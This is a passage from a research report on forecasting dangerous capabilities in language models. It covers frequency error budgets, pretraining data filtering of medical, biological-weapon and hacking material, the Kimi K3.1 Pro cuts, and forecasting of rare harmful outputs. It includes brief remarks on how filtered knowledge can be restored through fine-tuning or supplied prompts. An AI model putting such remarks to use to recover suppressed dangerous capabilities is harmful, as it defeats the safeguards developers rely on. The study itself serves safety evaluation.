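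Part of this error cancels because the frequencies must add up to 1. A steeper power law gives the common skills a larger share, which raises the whole curve. If the true α is 0.08 and the estimate is 0.28, the curve rises about threefold and the remaining error is about fivefold. With values of 0.4 and 0.6, the rise is smaller and the remaining error is about twelvefold. A forecaster can also avoid normalising by starting from a skill of known rank and frequency. The exponent is then needed only to extrapolate from that skill's rank to the rank of the rare one.

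An error in the threshold multiplies all of these. The last column assumes the threshold is also wrong by a factor of three in the same direction.

| Source of error in the frequency | Shift in the forecast | Shift with a threefold threshold error as well |
|---|---|---|
| Direct count wrong by a factor of 3 | 3 times | 9 times |
| Exponent wrong by 0.2 at rank one million, not renormalised | 16 times | 48 times |
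| The same, renormalised, with α between 0.08 and 0.28 | 5 times | 15 times |
| The same, starting from a known skill at rank 1,000 | 4 times | 12 times |

If a developer triples its training data with each new model, a ninefold error in the predicted data requirement makes the forecast two models too early or too late, and a 48-fold error makes it wrong by three or four models.

The error in the threshold is probably more than threefold. In Minniti and colleagues' parity experiment, one skill took about 17 times as long to learn as another, even though more examples needed it. A model also tends to learn the easy skills first among those that are equally common, so a threshold calibrated on the skills it has already learned will be too low for the rest, and the forecast will be too early.

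Assuming that learning time is proportional to 1/p adds another error, in the opposite direction. Networks trained with Adam in the 500-task parity experiment learned each task in a time proportional to p^(−0.81). If that held for the exploit example, the skill would appear after 4 trillion tokens instead of 10 trillion.

### Crossing a threshold on a smooth curve

The recipe assumes that a skill arrives at a fairly definite point. If performance on a task improves gradually instead, the forecaster has to choose the level that counts as having the capability and extrapolate the curve to that level. In *Coupled Scaling*, Wang works out what this involves. Suppose that the loss on a task at scale x is E + A·x^(−c), where E is the floor, A the coefficient and c the exponent. It reaches a chosen level ε at

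x = (A/(ε − E))^(1/c).

With a level of 0.5, the crossing point responds strongly to every constant:

| Coefficient A | Floor E | Exponent c | Scale at which the loss reaches 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.1 | 0.5 | 100 |
| 8 | 0.1 | 0.5 | 400 |
| 4 | 0.3 | 0.5 | 400 |
| 4 | 0.1 | 0.4 | 316 |

The order in which two tasks cross can therefore depend on factors unrelated to how often they come up in the data. The chosen level can also reverse the order. For example, a task with A = 2, E = 0.3 and the same exponent as the first-row task crosses a level of 0.9 at a scale of 11, before the first-row task does at 25. It crosses a level of 0.4 at a scale of 400, after the first-row task does at 178.

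The small exponents of language models make this worse. With c = 0.1, a 10% error in the coefficient moves the crossing point by a factor of 2.6.

Wang also reanalysed four model trajectories from the learning curves that Liu, Sun and colleagues had released, to test whether the order in which models learn a composite task and its own component is more consistent across models than the order for the same composite and an unrelated simple task. On a scale from 0 to 1, agreement between models was 0.07 lower for the true components when Wang dated each task by its steepest improvement, and 0.03 higher when Wang used the area under the learning curve. Both uncertainty ranges included zero. The apparent curriculum therefore depends on how one measures emergence, although four trajectories are too few to rule one out.

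### Removing data to delay a skill

The frequency account also makes a prediction that developers can test on purpose. If a filter removes 90% of the text that teaches a skill, p falls tenfold and the skill should need ten times as much training data. The last few per cent matter most:

| Share of relevant text removed | Predicted delay if time is proportional to 1/p | Predicted delay if time is proportional to p^(−0.81) |
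|---|---|---|
| 85% | 6.7 times | 4.6 times |
| 90% | 10 times | 6.5 times |
| 99% | 100 times | 42 times |

Real filters cover about this range. *DETER* (2026), a study of how to suppress a subject during pretraining, uses a document filter as a baseline. At the setting that best balances misses against false alarms, the filter leaves 15% of medical documents in the corpus. Catching 99% of them requires discarding a fifth of all the text, and more than half of the discarded documents are not medical.

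Rathi and Radford ran the closest test of the prediction. They trained models with 61 million to 1.8 billion parameters on educational web text, using medicine as a stand-in for a dangerous subject. They filtered whole medical documents out of the data for one set of models and only the medical tokens for another. For each filtered model, they calculated how much less compute an unfiltered model would need to reach the same loss on medical articles. At the largest size, it was about 30 times less for document filtering and more than 7,000 times less for token filtering. The filtered models scored around chance on two medical exams but were not noticeably worse on other subjects.

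These slowdowns are measured in compute, so they need converting to data. Rathi and Radford increased model size and data together, which makes compute grow roughly as the square of the data. A 30-fold slowdown in compute is then about 5.5-fold in data, which the frequency account would predict for a filter that misses 18% of the medical text. That is close to the 15% that the *DETER* filter misses at a comparable setting, though the filters differ and the match may be coincidence. The 7,000-fold slowdown is about 84-fold in data, so under the same account the token filter would have to miss only 1.2%.

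The slowdown also grew with model size, whereas a fixed delay should produce the same slowdown at every size. This does not clearly contradict a fixed delay, because medical text also requires general language skills, which filtering does not delay, and small models learn little medicine even without filtering. The slowdown could therefore start small and rise towards a limit set by the share of medical text that gets through the filter. Rathi and Radford instead describe their filtered models as having a smaller scaling exponent on medicine. If that pattern continued, the slowdown would grow without limit, and the frequency account would be wrong.

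Their experiment can't settle which is right. The models span only two orders of magnitude in compute, so the 7,000-fold figure presumably depends on extending the unfiltered loss curve below the smallest model. Besides removing examples, token filtering may actively lower the probability the model gives to medical words, because the model is often trained to predict other words in similar places but never medical ones. None of the solvable models includes this effect.

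A larger experiment tested whether filtering works but not how long it delays a skill. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) trained models with 6.9 billion parameters on 550 billion tokens, filtering the data to keep out knowledge related to biological weapons. Their strictest filter removed every document with at least two terms from a blocklist, or 8% of the pretraining documents and 9% of those in a shorter final phase. When the models had to judge each answer without seeing the alternatives, the filtered models did no better than chance. Because the experiment used one model size and one length of training, that result is compatible with any delay long enough to last through training.

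O'Brien and colleagues then tried to restore the knowledge by fine-tuning the filtered models on up to 305 million tokens of related text, but the models were hard to teach. The frequency account can explain this. If the removed documents were of average length, the filter took out about 47 billion tokens. Even if only half of those were relevant, the fine-tuning replaced little more than 1% of the relevant tokens.

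The filtered models could still use the missing facts when the prompt supplied them. A forecast based on frequency would at best predict what a model knows, and a model with a search tool can do more than its own knowledge allows.

### Kimi K3.1 Pro and the limits of filtering

In October 2026 the Chinese laboratory Moonshot published test results for a more worrying skill, hacking, in a much larger model. According to Constantin (2026), in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*, the company removed material related to cyberattacks from training before it released the model for download. On Moonshot's own test of exploiting real software flaws, the released version solved 81% of the tasks, and a version trained with that material solved 90.5%. The predecessor, Kimi K3, had solved 33.3%.

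The cuts doubled the failure rate but removed only about a sixth of the improvement over K3. K3 itself trailed the most capable American models. In an evaluation by British and American government institutes, published by the US standards agency NIST, K3 reached step 17 on average in a 32-step attack on a simulated company network, while those models reached step 28.5.

The comparison is weak evidence about the effect of frequencies in pretraining, because Moonshot cut material only from later stages. Maier (2026), in *Kimi K3.1 Pro*, reports that Moonshot noticed hacking ability rising steadily as it scaled up the training after pretraining. It traced the rise to security content in the general data for mid-training, an intermediate phase, and to security tasks in the reinforcement learning that followed. It removed both and kept the general coding tasks. A single pair of models also can't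 show whether the cuts delayed the capability. Showing a delay would require scores at several amounts of training, with and without the cuts, and the share of relevant material that Moonshot removed.

### Skills made of other skills, and skills learned by practice

Moonshot's cuts had a modest effect, as one would expect if hacking mostly combines ordinary programming skills. To exploit a flaw, a model has to read unfamiliar code, keep track of what is in memory, write a program and fix it when it fails. These skills all come up in text unrelated to attacks.

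Putting a composed skill's own frequency into the recipe gives the wrong forecast. Suppose that writing exploits helps with one token in a billion, while each component skill helps with at least one in 10 million. If combining the components takes little extra data, the composed skill will appear about 100 times earlier than its own frequency suggests. The composite parity task in the 2025 study by Michaud, Parker-Sartori and Tegmark was an extreme case, since no network learned it without its parts. Forecasting a composed skill therefore requires a list of its components and an estimate of how hard they are to combine. The dependence on components also makes filtering difficult, because removing the components of exploit writing would also remove the ability to program.

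Reinforcement learning changes the account more fundamentally. The model attempts tasks, and training makes the successful attempts more likely. The developer chooses how often each task comes up, regardless of how often it occurs on the internet. In the simplest version, the model also learns only when an attempt succeeds, so a model that succeeds once in a thousand attempts learns a thousand times as often as one that succeeds once in a million. The time to learn a task therefore depends on how good the model already is at it when reinforcement learning starts, which depends on the components it learned earlier.

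A forecaster could perhaps replace p with the product of the task's share of practice and the initial success rate. But the success rate changes during training and rises when the model practises related tasks, and a fixed frequency can't represent either effect.

Model size also complicates forecasting, even in ordinary pretraining. Huang and colleagues found that small models can forget a rare task between one example and the next, so the recipe's answer of "more data" may be wrong for these models.

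### Forecasts that need no frequencies

Another approach is to look for early signs of the capability itself. In 2024, Snell and colleagues proposed fine-tuning smaller models to predict what larger ones will do. On the frequency account, fine-tuning raises the share of useful examples from perhaps one in 100 million to nearly all. A small model that then learns the task quickly probably had the components and lacked only exposure. If it still fails, it may lack components or capacity, though the fine-tuning may also have been too short, as the filtered models of O'Brien and colleagues illustrate. This method avoids counting anything in the training text, and it also suggests what a determined user could get out of a model that anyone can download.

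Rarity can also mean that a finished model misbehaves only once in many thousands of requests. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) presents a way to predict such failures from a small test. For each request, the researchers measure the probability that the model produces the harmful output, even if it never does so in the test. They then examine how large this probability is for the worst request in 100, in 1,000 and so on.

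Their method rests on a regularity in these worst cases. If p is the probability for the worst request in n, then −log p falls as a power of n. In an invented example, suppose the worst request in 100 has a probability of 0.1% and the worst in 1,000 has 1%. Then −log p has fallen by a third, and it should fall by a third again with each further factor of ten:

| Number of requests | −log p of the worst one | Probability of the harmful output |
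|---|---|---|
| 100 | 6.9 | 0.1% |
| 1,000 | 4.6 | 1% |
| 10,000 | 3.1 | 5% |
| 100,000 | 2.0 | 13% |
| 1,000,000 | 1.4 | 26% |

Extreme value theory, the statistics of maxima, gives a reason to expect this pattern for many distributions. Jones and colleagues fit the line to the ten highest values in the test set. They tested the method on requests for instructions to make 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances, with up to 100,000 generated requests for each. When they used 900 requests to forecast the risk at 90,000, the prediction was within a factor of ten of the true risk in 86% of cases. It was too low about a third of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fits a bell curve to all the values.

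These forecasts are much more accurate than the error budget for skill frequencies allows, but the problem is easier because Jones and colleagues hold the model fixed and increase the number of requests. Their method therefore can't predict what a larger model will learn. It also assumes that the test requests resemble the later ones, and attackers change their requests when the old ones fail. Because the method uses only ten values, the forecast is sensitive to which requests are in the test.

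*Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) gives a newer way to estimate the risk of each request and uses it in the same kind of forecast. If one request in 1,000 exceeds a danger level, for example, the chance that at least one of 1,000 new requests will exceed it is 63%. The test used 7,725 requests (25 paraphrases of each of 309 questions), with 30% for fitting and 70% for checking. The forecast therefore covered only a little more than twice as many requests as the fit, while Jones and colleagues forecast for a hundred times as many.
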